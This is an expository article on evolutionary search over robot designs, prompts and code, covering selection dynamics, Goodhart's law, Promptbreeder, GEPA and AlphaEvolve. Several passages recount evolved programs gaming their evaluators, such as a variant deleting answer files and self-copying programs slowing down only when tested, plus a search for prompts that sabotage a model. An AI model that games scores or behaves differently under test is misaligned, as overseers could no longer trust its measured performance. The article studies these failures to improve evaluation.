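# Automated evolutionary search over prompts, code and agent designs

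## Evolutionary search and the scores it optimises, before language models

Evolutionary search is a method of design by repeated variation and selection. A program generates many candidate designs, scores them, copies the better ones with small changes, and then scores the copies. Researchers have used it for decades to produce robot gaits, lens systems, electronic circuits and software. Since 2022 they have also used large language models to write the changes, and they now apply the method to prompts, programs (as in Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve) and AI agents that edit their own code (as in the Darwin Gödel Machine). Typically a person sets up the scoring, starts the run and looks at the results, but nobody reads the designs produced along the way. Researchers had already learned a good deal about what such a process selects before they used language models, and most of it still applies.

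### The loop

Suppose an engineer wants a four-legged robot to walk, and twelve numbers set the timing and strength of its joints. She generates 100 random settings of those numbers, runs each one in a physics simulator and records how far the robot travels before it falls. With most settings the robot collapses immediately, and with a few it lurches forward half a metre. A program then picks parents from among the better settings, copies them, changes one or two numbers in each copy at random, and runs the 100 new settings. Many of the changes shorten the distance, but a few add some centimetres, and those settings are more likely to become parents in the next round. After several hundred rounds the robot may cross the room, even though the program was given no information about how to walk.

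Each setting is a variant, or candidate, and the 100 together form the population. The simulator and the distance measurement make up the evaluator. The fitness function is the rule that turns a variant's behaviour into a number. A random alteration is a mutation, one round is a generation, and the time a round takes is the cycle time. A variant's lineage is the chain of parents from it back to the starting point. The intended goal is what the engineer wants, a robot that walks, and distance travelled only approximates it.

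Genetic programming, the branch of evolutionary search closest to this subject, evolves computer programs. A classical mutation replaces a randomly chosen piece of a program with randomly generated code.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) compares the fitness function to a horse breeder who mates the fastest animals. The comparison is fair but limited, because a breeder also looks at the horses and the program has only the fitness score.

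### How fast a high score spreads

The usual way to pick parents is tournament selection. The program draws a few variants at random, makes the one with the best score a parent, and repeats this until it has enough parents. *Untangling the Effects of Down-Sampling and Selection in Genetic Programming* (2023) explains that larger tournaments make selection stronger, because a mediocre variant is less likely to win against seven rivals than against one. Only the order of the scores matters, so a variant that narrowly beats the rest is as likely to become a parent as one that beats them tenfold.

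Goldberg and Deb, in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, worked out what this does to a population over time. Let p be the share of the population that consists of copies of the top scorer, and let each tournament have two entrants. A lesser variant wins only if both entrants are lesser variants, which happens with probability (1 − p)². If nothing mutates, the expected share of the top scorer in the next generation is therefore

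1 − (1 − p)²

and the share of everything else squares itself every generation. One variant in a hundred becomes 2% of the population after one generation and 4% after two. After six generations the share is about 47%, after seven 72%, and after nine more than 99%. Tournaments of four entrants halve the time: the top scorer reaches 47% after three generations.

This calculation applies whatever the reason for a high score, so a variant that scores highest because of a fault in the evaluator spreads through the population as fast as a real improvement would. If each cycle takes ten minutes, an exploit that starts in one variant out of a hundred spreads to most of the population in a little over an hour.

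Real runs differ from the formula because of mutation and chance. Mutation breaks some of the copies, so Goldberg and Deb multiply the growth factor by the fraction that survive intact. The early growth factor in two-entrant tournaments is about 2, so if mutation ruins the winning trait in one copy out of five, the trait still multiplies by 1.6 per generation. Mutation has to ruin about half the copies to stop the spread. Chance matters because the formula gives only expected shares. A single top scorer in a population of 100 has about a 13% chance of entering none of the first generation's 100 tournaments, if the program draws the entrants independently. Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini (2025), in *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms*, study this kind of accident under the name of genetic drift. Many systems avoid the loss by carrying the best variant over unchanged,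 which also protects exploits.

### Keeping a population varied

Fast takeover is a problem even when the winning variant is sound, because a population of near-copies has little variation left to recombine or build on. One old remedy is to divide the population into islands that each run their own selection and occasionally exchange good variants. A top scorer can then fill its own island quickly, but it spreads to other islands only through these exchanges.

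Another remedy is an archive, a stored set of earlier variants from which the program can draw new parents, so a design that lost out twenty generations ago remains available. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015) introduced a structured archive called MAP-Elites. The researcher chooses some features by which variants can differ and divides the space of those features into cells. Each cell stores the best individual found so far, called its elite (Mouret, 2018, *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*). A new variant competes only with the elite of its own cell, so the search produces a map of the best designs found of each kind.

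One experiment in the collection by Lehman and colleagues shows the benefit of this approach. The researchers wanted a six-legged robot to have many gaits in reserve in case of damage, so they used six features, each measuring the fraction of time that one foot touched the ground. They assumed that the cell for zero contact on all six feet would stay empty, but the search filled it with a robot that flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. This was a legitimate solution to the problem as set, and a search for only the fastest gait could easily have discarded its ancestors.

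Islands and cells slow the spread of an exploit, which has to reach each one separately, but they do not eliminate it. Every cell uses the same evaluator, so a mutated copy of the exploit that lands in a new cell will beat an ordinary elite there too.

### Four exploited evaluators

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* collects 32 first-hand accounts from more than 50 researchers, many of which describe evaluators that measured something other than what their builders intended. The organisers chose the accounts from 90 submissions for being surprising, so the collection cannot be used to estimate how often such mismatches occur, but it records in some detail how they happened and how people discovered them.

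In 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of jointed blocks, scoring them by their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. He got tall, rigid bodies that fell over, so he had to let each creature settle before the measurement began. Peter Krcah later tried to evolve jumping in similar creatures. He first scored the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached, and some runs produced a static tower. So he changed the score to the height reached by whichever block had started lowest. Some creatures then scored nearly ten times better, which looked like success until Krcah watched them move and found that they were exploiting the new score. They had a heavy head on a long thin pole, and they kicked off, fell head first and swung their foot up into the air as they went over.

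GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving patches, and it scores each patched program by the number of tests it passes. When GenProg was applied to a faulty sorting program, the tests checked only that the output was in order. It produced a version that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In another experiment, the evaluator compared each program's output with correct answers held in text files. After several generations, many variants with perfect scores appeared at once, but the researchers read the programs and found them plainly broken. One variant had deleted the answer files when it ran, and without those files the evaluator gave full marks to it and to other variants. Perfect scores spread without needing the seven generations of the takeover calculation, because the damaged evaluator also raised the scores of programs that had inherited nothing from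 the variant that deleted the files.

In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve a controller for the cable that stops an aircraft landing on a carrier. He expected the search to take many generations, but it almost immediately produced controllers with nearly perfect scores, even for heavy bombers. Suspicious, he checked the evolutionary algorithm, found no fault in it, and turned to the simulator. The evolved controllers were applying a force so large that it overflowed the number that stored it and rolled over to zero, which the evaluator scored as a perfectly gentle stop.

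Charles Ofria wanted to study small self-copying programs without letting them evolve to copy themselves faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying rates stayed flat at first but then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that programs had evolved to stop copying when those inputs appeared and copy quickly otherwise. Randomising the inputs helped, but programs then evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying, so some of them passed each test by chance. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each lineage in the ordinary environment and deleting any program that copied faster than its ancestors there.

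Krcah, Feldt and the GenProg researchers noticed scores that were too good or came too soon, and Ofria noticed a rate that changed when it should have stayed constant. In each case, someone who knew roughly what to expect then inspected the behaviour or the code. An exploit that raised scores gradually, at about the pace people hoped for, would not have prompted them to look, so a collection like this one is bound to include too few such exploits.

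### Goodhart's law

The general name for this problem is Goodhart's law, after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who described it in monetary policy in 1975. Its popular wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses a simple model to show when the law is weak and when it is strong. It writes the measure as M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and ξ is the discrepancy. If the discrepancies follow a normal distribution, so that very large ones are very rare, the law is weak. If they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the law is strong, and among the highest values of M, a higher measure goes with a worse result. Software exploits look more like the second case. The tests are a decent guide to the merit of most sorting programs, but for a few, such as one that returns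 an empty list, the gap between score and merit is as large as it can be, and selection favours those few.

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, divide the law into four types by mechanism. In the regressional type, selection on an imperfect measure also selects for noise. In the extremal type, selection pushes into a region where the relation between measure and goal no longer holds, as when Feldt's controllers reached forces that the simulator could not represent. In the causal type, the regulator's own action breaks the relation, and in the adversarial type, an agent with different goals breaks it.

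### How selection rewards luck

The regressional type can occur even when the evaluator has no faults. An AI agent that succeeds on 40% of attempts will solve 20 out of 50 tasks on average, but its score will vary from one test to the next with a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6 / 50), or about 7 percentage points. If 80 identical copies of the agent each attempt 50 tasks, their scores will differ only by chance. The highest of 80 draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 2.4 standard errors above the mean, so the best copy should score about 57%. Someone who saw only that score would report a gain of 17 points, even though the agent had not improved.

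Testing each agent on more tasks makes the best score less inflated by chance. With 500 tasks per agent, the standard error falls to about 2 points and the best of 80 should score about 45%. But every task takes time and money, so people running a search that scores thousands of variants have a reason to keep the test short.

Lucky scores also hide real improvements. If an agent with a true success rate of 45% joins those 80, it gets the top score on the 50-task test only about 6% of the time. If the archive then records the lucky winner's 57% and never scores that agent again, a later variant with a true rate of 50% will usually look worse. Miller and Goldberg's *Genetic Algorithms, Tournament Selection, and the Effects of Noise* gives a quantitative model of tournaments with noisy scores that predicts how much the noise delays a population's convergence for a given tournament size.

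In practice, variants are rarely identical, and a high score usually reflects both merit and luck. If true success rates have a mean of 40% and a standard deviation of 5 points, and the test adds its 7 points of noise, the best estimate of the true rate for a variant that scored 57% is about 46%. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of agents, treats regressional Goodhart as the easiest type to beat because anyone who knows the size of the noise can correct for it with Bayes' rule. This correction doesn't help when an empty list passes every test.

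### Telling gaming, overfitting and luck apart

A variant games the score when it scores higher by exploiting the evaluator instead of serving the intended goal. It overfits when it improves on the cases used for scoring but not on others, whether or not it exploits the evaluator. It is lucky when it scores high by chance but is no better than before.

A circuit that Adrian Thompson evolved on a reconfigurable chip is a good example of overfitting. After 5,000 generations it could tell two frequencies apart perfectly, but it worked only at the temperature of his laboratory and relied on manufacturing quirks of that one chip. The circuit did the intended task without exploiting a loophole in the scoring, but only under conditions narrower than anyone would have chosen.

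Different checks separate the three:

| What raised the score | Run again on the same cases | Run on new cases, same evaluator | Judged by the intended goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck | falls back | falls back | no gain |
| Overfitting | holds | falls back | little gain outside the scored cases |
| Gaming the score | holds | often holds | little or no gain |
| Real improvement | holds | holds | gain |

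The third row matters most for what follows. The standard safeguard in machine learning is a held-out test, which uses cases the search never sees. It works against luck and overfitting, but it would not have exposed GenProg's repair, because an empty list counts as sorted for every input.

Gaming a score and overfitting can be hard to tell apart. Lehman and colleagues describe a learning experiment in which simulated agents had to find out which objects were food and which were poison. Some networks evolved that answered correctly while ignoring nearly all their sensory input. The experimenters had always alternated food and poison, so the networks simply reversed their last response. This looks like gaming because the trick would have scored just as well on new objects in the same alternating order, but it also looks like overfitting because it failed as soon as the order was random. The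 choice of label matters less than testing the networks with a random order.

None of the three requires a variant to intend anything. Krcah's pole had no representation of its jumping score, and Ofria's programs had no concept of being tested. Mutations happened to produce code that stopped copying on certain inputs, and the filter deleted variants that appeared to copy faster, so the code that remained looked like concealment. Researchers say that such programs "cheat" or "play dead", which describes the outcome well enough, but an exploit in a selected variant is not by itself evidence that the variant was aiming at one. Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial type, which does involve an agent with its own goals, is an additional possibility, but it isn't needed to explain these cases.

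### When a language model writes the mutations

For most of the field's history mutations were random. Random changes to code nearly always break it, so they almost never produce a repair that requires several coordinated edits. *Evolution through Large Models* (Lehman, Jain and colleagues, 2022) compared random mutation with mutation by a language model, using a short function that adds four bits and returns the remainder after division by two. The researchers planted up to five bugs in the function, four misnamed variables and a wrong divisor, and measured how often a single mutation fixed them all. With random mutation the success rate fell exponentially as the number of bugs increased, and none of 100,000 trials fixed all five. A language model with 300 million parameters, very small even for 2022, did fix all five in one mutation.

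The model had learned from code edits on GitHub, each paired with the programmer's short message describing the change, so it could take such a message as an instruction. In the main experiment, the program chose at random among three messages, one of which asked for a "small change" to the function. The function built simulated walking robots, a domain in which the model had no training. Starting from one mediocre hand-written example and using MAP-Elites to keep the results, the search generated hundreds of thousands of working programs.

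*Evolving Code with A Large Language Model* (Hemberg, Moskal and O'Reilly, 2024) describes a version of genetic programming that keeps the familiar evolutionary operators but carries them out by prompting a language model. Edits now draw on knowledge of programming and, if the prompt describes the task, of the task as well. The rest of the loop can stay the same. Selection still depends only on scores, so the takeover and best-of-80 calculations apply unchanged.

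Informed mutation reduces variety. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had a language model mutate a program 300 times in a chain. They accepted every valid result without selection, so any loss of variety had to come from the model. They repeated this with 50 wordings of the instruction and three starting programs, and counted distinct program structures, ignoring differences such as "left" for "right". Classical random mutation visited about 143 structures per chain. The median chain with the language model visited about 10, and many chains ended up alternating between a few programs.

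The wording of the prompt had a large effect that was hard to predict. Asking for "exploratory modifications" produced nearly as much variety as random mutation, while asking for "a small mutation" kept most chains within a single structure. GPT-5 Mini with reasoning switched on reached as many as 225 structures and Claude Sonnet 4 as few as one, but each combination of model and prompt had only one chain, so these comparisons are weak. The experiment used a small artificial language for steering agents on a grid and compared programs by form rather than behaviour, so the figures may not carry over to Python or to larger models. Gurkan and colleagues suggest running such chains before a search to find a prompt that sustains exploration, and adding explicit ways to preserve diversity where the search needs it.

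## Evolving prompts, from 2023

A prompt is the text that a language model receives along with a question, and small changes in its wording can change how many questions the model gets right. Adding "Let's think step by step", for example, makes a model write out its reasoning and often improves its arithmetic. Prompts were an obvious early target for evolutionary search because they are short, a language model can rewrite one in a single call, and a program can score one quickly by running it on a hundred questions with known answers. Almost any text is a valid prompt, which is not true of code. The search also needs no access to the model's weights, so it works on models available only as a paid service.

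An early system, Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), had a language model write candidate prompts and kept the best, but its developers gave up on repeated rounds because quality levelled off after about three. *Promptbreeder* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, 2023), from Google DeepMind, responded to this plateau with an evolutionary search designed to keep its population varied. OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting) and EvoPrompt appeared at about the same time. OPRO produces new prompts with a single elaborate instruction and scores them on a small fixed set of problems. EvoPrompt starts from hand-written prompts and uses fixed instructions to mutate and combine them, whereas Promptbreeder evolves the instructions as well as the prompts.

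### How Promptbreeder works

The population has 50 members. Each usually holds two task prompts and one mutation prompt, which is an instruction for rewriting task prompts. The model gets the question with the first task prompt and writes out some working. It then gets that working with the second task prompt and gives its answer. The researchers wrote a starting list of mutation prompts, including "Modify this instruction in a way that no self-respecting LLM would!"

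A person starts a run by supplying a one-line description of the problem. For GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems, it was "Solve the math word problem, giving your answer as an arabic numeral". The program adds a random mutation prompt and a random "thinking style", such as a suggestion to break the problem into smaller parts, and asks the model to continue the text. Different draws give different task prompts, and one of the first for GSM8K was a request for a diagram.

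The score is the share of correct answers on 100 questions drawn at random from the training set. Selection uses two-entrant tournaments, and a mutated copy of the winner overwrites the loser. A run typically takes 1,000 to 2,000 scorings. For each mutation the program picks one of nine operators at random, and these fall into five classes:

- Direct mutation applies the mutation prompt to the current task prompt, or ignores the current one and asks the model for a list of hints about the problem.
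- Estimation of distribution mutation shows the model a list of good prompts and asks it to continue the list. In one version the prompts run from worst to best but the heading claims the opposite, because with an honest heading the model stayed too close to the last entry.
- Hypermutation rewrites the mutation prompt. One form generates a new one from the problem description and a thinking style. The other gives the model the old one with the words "Please summarize and improve the following instruction". The program then applies the new mutation prompt to the task prompt immediately, so its effect shows up in the next score.
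- Lamarckian mutation works backwards: the model sees working that led to correct answers and guesses what the instruction was.
- Crossover sometimes swaps in a task prompt from another member of the population, and context shuffling changes the worked examples in runs that use them.

The system is called self-referential because of hypermutation, which seems to have helped. In a GSM8K run, the form of hypermutation that starts from the problem description produced a child that outscored its parent 42% of the time, against 12% for direct mutation and 6% for Lamarckian mutation. Removing any of the self-referential operators lowered results in nearly every test. But the 42% doesn't measure how often prompts really improved, because the scores are noisy. At 80% accuracy, a score on 100 questions has a standard error of 4 points, so an exact copy of the parent would beat the parent's recorded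 score on a fresh batch almost half the time. The ranking of the operators is more informative, since an operator at 6% must usually make prompts worse.

The most successful evolved mutation prompt in that run was "Please summarise and improve the following instruction", with a success rate of 24%. It differs by only one letter from the researchers' hypermutation instruction.

### What won

Fernando and colleagues compared Promptbreeder with APE, OPRO and Plan-and-Solve, a hand-written prompt that asks the model to plan first, all on Google's PaLM 2-L. On GSM8K, Promptbreeder scored 83.9%, OPRO 80.2%, APE 77.9% and the better version of Plan-and-Solve 60.5%. Promptbreeder also beat the other PaLM 2-L methods on the remaining seven sets of arithmetic and commonsense questions, although Plan-and-Solve on an older OpenAI model beat it on one of them. In a separate test on recognising hate speech,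 Promptbreeder scored 89%, against 80% for a one-line instruction. These results are dated and reflect how sensitive one 2023 model was to its prompt.

The program picks the prompt with the highest training score of the whole run, and luck inflates that score. If prompts with a true accuracy of 80% were scored 1,000 times, the highest score would be about 92%. The figures above don't have this bias because they come from test questions outside the training set.

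The winning prompt for GSM8K was the word "SOLUTION" followed by a stray quotation mark. It beat OPRO's best, "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step". For AddSub, a set of addition and subtraction problems, the second of the two winning prompts was "You know what's cool? A million dollars." CommonsenseQA asks questions such as where a revolving door would serve as a security measure, but the description given to the program wrongly called them maths problems. The best prompt after a full run still contained this error, and it scored 85.4%.

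When the search could also evolve worked examples, the two winning prompts for AddSub shrank to "The mutant" and "mutant", with an accuracy of 87.1%. One of the examples contained the controls of a video game. Fernando and colleagues explain that the examples dominated the score, and the prompts drifted into nonsense because they had little effect. Selection acts on the prompts and examples together, so text that has no effect can be inherited along with text that helps. A phrase's appearance in a winning prompt is therefore poor evidence that it helps, and the way to check is to delete it and score the prompt again.

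### The limit on self-reference

Fernando and colleagues limit their claim in an appendix, where they say that Promptbreeder invents new ways of generating mutants but not of evaluating them. Selection depends entirely on a score supplied from outside the system. The order in which the model receives the prompts is also fixed.

An "improved" mutation prompt is one that produces prompts that score higher on the same kind of question under the same marking. If the marking has a fault, a better mutation prompt may only help the search exploit it sooner, and nothing in the loop would detect this. But a fixed evaluator also prevents the search from rewriting its tests, which could otherwise let it reach 100% by making them easy.

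### GEPA: showing the model what went wrong

A score of zero on a programming task doesn't show why the program failed, even if the compiler printed the exact line of the error. Promptbreeder's mutations make almost no use of such diagnostic information. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) built a method around it, *GEPA* (short for Genetic-Pareto).

GEPA takes a prompt from its pool and runs it on a few training questions. It records the execution trace, which includes the model's reasoning and any searches or other tool calls with their results, and adds any text feedback from the evaluator, such as an error message. A language model uses this record to identify which part of the prompt led to the failures, then writes a new version to address them. If the new version does better on the same questions, GEPA scores it on a larger validation set and adds it to the pool. At the end, it returns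 the prompt with the highest average score on the validation set.

The Pareto part of GEPA is how it chooses parents. Suppose prompt A solves questions 1 to 6 and prompt B solves only question 7. A search that always builds on the prompt with the best average would drop B and lose whatever B gets right about question 7. GEPA keeps each prompt that has the best score on at least one question, unless another prompt matches or beats it on every question. It then draws parents at random, in proportion to the number of questions on which they have the best score. This is the idea of MAP-Elites, with questions in place of cells. On four tasks, this selection method raised the average score by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always mutating the best prompt.

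Agrawal and colleagues compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes a model's weights to make answers with above-average scores more likely. Both methods started from Qwen3 8B, a small open model, and GRPO used 24,000 attempts per task.

| Task | Start | GRPO | GEPA | Attempts used by GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
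| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (checking claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (delegating tasks without leaking private data) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME-2025 (competition maths) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA used most of its attempts to score candidates and learned from only 79 to 737 training attempts. GRPO did better on AIME-2025, but its 6-point lead amounts to about two of the set's 30 problems. I would not conclude from the table that evolving prompts generally works better than reinforcement learning. GRPO gained only one point on HotpotQA after 24,000 attempts and lost one on IFBench, so it may not have been a strong baseline there, although Agrawal and colleagues report a similar result when they trained all the weights instead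 of a small add-on.

GEPA's prompts are very different from "SOLUTION". One is for writing the second search query in a system that looks up documents twice. According to the prompt, the first search usually covers only one of the things in the question, and the second should look for what is missing. The prompt includes an example about the population of Madeira, which appears to be left over from a training question. A person can read this prompt, decide whether they agree with it, and correct it.

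A readable prompt can still have effects that a reader would not predict. Agrawal and colleagues also ran GEPA in reverse, rewarding prompts that made GPT-5 Mini fail while still describing the task correctly. The winning prompt mixed the ordinary instructions with trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins, and accuracy on AIME-2025 fell from 76% to 10%. The researchers found that accuracy fell because most answers ended with the placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of a number.

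### Whether the gains hold on new questions

One variant of GEPA, which also merges prompts from different lineages, scored 28.2 on the IFBench test questions, almost 9 points below its starting prompt. Its final prompt had scored higher than the starting prompt on the validation questions.

Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, measured how easily this can happen. They ran GEPA and SkillOpt, which edits a document of advice for the model and keeps only edits that raise a validation score, on DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. If a search tries k candidates on n questions and none is truly better than the start, the best will still appear to gain roughly

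(σ / √n) × √(2 ln k)

where σ is the standard deviation, from question to question, of the difference between the candidate's score and the starting prompt's.

For SkillOpt with DeepSeek on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, n was 50, k was 20 and σ was 0.24, so the formula gives 8.3 points. This runs a little high, as a simulation of pure luck gave a median of 6.2. SkillOpt gained 6.0 points on validation but only 0.4 on the test. GEPA also gained 6.0 points on validation, but it had tried only three candidates on 100 questions, where luck alone would rarely produce more than 4.9. Its gain held up on the test, where accuracy rose from 85.2% to 90.8%. Giummarra and colleagues attribute most of that rise to more answers being complete and correctly formatted, rather than to better mathematics. With Qwen, accuracy rose from 82.8% to 90.4%, and the mathematics seems to have improved.

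On HotpotQA, neither method helped either model. With Qwen, SkillOpt's validation score rose from 62.0 to 77.6, but its test score fell by 3.2 points. The lack of improvement does not directly contradict the 2025 result, because Agrawal's system had to search for its documents, while Giummarra's models received them with the question.

The amount of training data also matters. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) proves that results carry over to new questions when the training set is much larger than the prompt is long, but may not when the prompt is long relative to the set. Intuitively, a long enough prompt has room for the answers. Leakage is the extreme case. In an experiment in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), accuracy was 95.3% when the optimiser received the test examples as feedback and 73.4% when it did not. In *MAGE*, Singh (2026) reports that GEPA with 30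 training questions lowered accuracy on hard arithmetic from 62.4% to 34.0%, but this is weak evidence because he used his own version of GEPA and only 50 test questions.

A held-out test can also be too similar to the training set. *TextReg* (2026) describes prompts that grow longer as they collect narrow instructions, still do well on new questions from the same source, but get worse on harder or slightly different tasks. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, 2026) ran six optimisers on eight models, using 559 chess puzzles for the search and another 559 for the test. Four models improved significantly, the best from 26.3% to 33.9%. Three of those four then played up to ten moves from ordinary openings against a chess engine, and none showed a significant improvement in the average quality of its moves.

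### Whether prompts carry over to other models

An evolved prompt should help other models if it describes the task, but it may not if it compensates for one model's tendencies. Agrawal and colleagues took prompts that GEPA had evolved on Qwen3 8B and ran them unchanged on GPT-4.1 Mini. The average score rose by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 for prompts evolved on GPT-4.1 Mini itself.

Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Optimize Cheap, Deploy Strong*, reduced the cost of searching for prompts. Over 96% of the tokens in their searches were spent answering questions, so they used the cheapest model available for that and a strong model to write the edits. When they moved the resulting prompts to more expensive models, the prompts matched or beat those from searches run on the expensive models themselves in 36 of 48 comparisons, at less than a fifth of the search cost. The cheap searches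 produced longer prompts with more explicit rules and many more words in capitals. Oved and colleagues suggest that a weak model needs explicit instructions, which then also help a strong one. However, they found that on some tasks no prompt made much difference, so matching another search's results on those tasks is easy.

Other results from 2026 are less encouraging:

- On a set of hard inference questions, *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) found that prompts optimised for one model changed the accuracy of others by −1.4% on average.
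- In *APO-DD* (2026), where the task was to separate overlapping conversations, some prompts that had helped Qwen3.5-9B left Gemma-4-12B worse off than the starting prompt.
- *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) evolved prompts for more varied creative writing. They helped larger models on every measure of diversity and novelty, but prompts moved from two other small models to Qwen3-1.7B kept only about two thirds of the diversity gain.

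In *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* (2026), prompts evolved on Qwen3 8B mostly helped other models, though they remained specific to their task. The paper suggests that these prompts captured the structure of the task. *Surrogate Fidelity* attributes its negative result to prompts fitted to one model's failures not fixing another's. Both explanations could be right, but neither experiment separates the parts of a prompt that describe the task from the parts that correct one model's failures.

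The chess study covers the most pairings of prompt and model. Of 49 transfers of a prompt from one model to another, 31 raised accuracy, 16 lowered it and 2 made no difference. The prompt from Jev 1.13, a weak system that can only choose from a list of legal moves, helped all seven other models. The prompt from Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite had the largest gain on its own model but harmed five of the other seven. Anyone who switches models therefore has to score the old prompt again, however well it did before.

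## Evolving programs: FunSearch, AlphaEvolve and their successors

A language model writes the mutations during the search, but the evolved program is ordinary code that, unlike an evolved prompt, can run without a language model. In some fields, a computer can also check exactly whether the program's output is correct.

### FunSearch

FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023, searches among programs that build mathematical objects instead of among the objects themselves. For example, to find a network of 50 points with as many links as possible but no triangles or loops of four links, a standard method starts from a random network, adds or removes one link at a time, and keeps the changes that raise the score. FunSearch instead changes a program that builds the network. A person writes the evaluator and a simple first version of one Python function.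 A language model reads some earlier versions and writes a new one, and the evaluator runs it and scores whatever it builds. FunSearch divides the programs into separate groups, called islands, to keep them varied.

In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) explain why searching for programs that build mathematical objects can work better than searching for the objects directly. A search that changes a graph one link at a time can get stuck on any of countless mediocre graphs. Many of the best objects have a short description in code, while these mediocre ones may not. Several different programs can also build the same object, which gives the search more ways to reach it. However, a call to a language model takes far more computation than changing one link, so the search can try only thousands or even millions of times fewer candidates.

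FunSearch found new solutions to the cap set problem, which is to find large sets of points with no three in a line, and better rules for packing items into bins. But it could evolve only 10 to 20 lines of code and needed millions of samples from small models, and larger models didn't improve its results.

### AlphaEvolve's loop

AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) is FunSearch's successor. The user supplies an evaluation function, which runs a candidate program and returns one or more numbers, and a starting program, which must run but can perform poorly. Comment lines in the starting program mark the only blocks that the search may change.

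The system draws a parent from its database, along with several other programs as inspiration. It assembles a prompt from their code, their scores and instructions for improving the parent. The user can add equations, advice or whole research papers. The system can also choose at random among alternative phrasings in a template. A language model can write extra instructions, which evolve in a separate database, much as Promptbreeder's mutation prompts did.

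The model replies with edits that each quote a passage of the current code exactly and give its replacement, so the rest of a long file stays unchanged. In one example, the parent is an image classifier, and the edits increase its processing blocks from three to six and change the training algorithm. For short programs, the model can rewrite all the code instead. AlphaEvolve used two models that have since been superseded. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote many proposals quickly, and Gemini 2.0 Pro wrote fewer but better ones.

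Next, the evaluator runs the edited program. This can take seconds, but Novikov and colleagues consider about 100 hours of computing per variant acceptable. To avoid spending that long on broken programs, the user can order the tests from easy to hard in a cascade, where a variant reaches each stage only if it did well on the earlier ones. If the first stage takes a minute and eliminates nine out of ten variants, and the final test takes an hour, scoring 1,000 variants takes about 117 hours instead of 1,000.

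Some qualities, such as the simplicity of a program, are hard to express as a formula. A language model can grade these, and the system either adds the grade to the other scores or uses it to reject the variant. The score then depends partly on a model's judgement, which is easier to fool than a calculation. Novikov and colleagues allow this kind of grading but say they have not optimised the system for it.

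Finally, the new program goes into the database with its scores and output. The database combines ideas from MAP-Elites and island populations. Using several scores often improved results even when only one mattered. Novikov and colleagues suggest that programs that excel on different measures tend to have different structures, so showing the model several of them in a prompt leads it to make more varied proposals.

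All these steps run concurrently, so AlphaEvolve has no sharply separated generations. The time each variant takes to get from prompt to database limits how fast a lineage can advance, because the next mutation cannot build on a variant until it is stored.

Novikov and colleagues compare the two systems as follows:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | one function | a whole file |
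| Length of evolved code | up to 10–20 lines | up to hundreds of lines |
| Language | Python | any |
| Time to score a variant | at most 20 minutes on one processor | hours, in parallel, on accelerator chips |
| Samples from the language model | millions | thousands |
| Effect of a stronger model | none | better results |
| What the prompt contains | earlier solutions | earlier solutions, background and feedback |
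| Scores | one | one or several |

The drop from millions of samples to thousands makes slow tests practical. The search still produces too much code to read, since 4,000 variants of 250 lines each come to a million lines.

Novikov and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which mattered. On a matrix multiplication problem, results got worse without the background information, the evolving instructions, the larger model or the freedom to edit the whole file. They used only three runs per setting, so it is less certain which part matters most.

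### Evolving a search instead of an answer

If each call to a language model produces one network, 1,000 calls test 1,000 networks. A simple link-by-link search can test more than that in a second, an advantage that is hard to overcome when scoring is quick. Georgiev and colleagues get around this with what they call search mode, in which the evolving programs search for a good object instead of building one directly. Each program runs for a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, and its score is that of the best object it finds. One slow call to the model can therefore produce a program that tests millions of objects.

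Each program starts from the best object found so far, so selection favours programs that can improve on it. Programs that search broadly tend to do best early, and those that make fine adjustments do best later. A chain of specialised programs often produces the final record, and the last of them might achieve little from a random start.

Luck also does less harm here than in a short test of agents. If a program happens to find a network with a record number of links, anyone who recounts the links will get the same number, so luck cannot inflate the record. Luck can still make a poor program a parent, which wastes computing time.

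Search mode, in which the evolving program chooses what to try, grew out of a failed first attempt. Georgiev and colleagues had asked the model for a mathematical function directly, and they spent most of the run waiting for the model. To get more out of each call, they also scored thousands of simple transformations of every function it proposed. This tied the search to their choice of transformations, and the evolved functions exploited errors in the numerical scoring.

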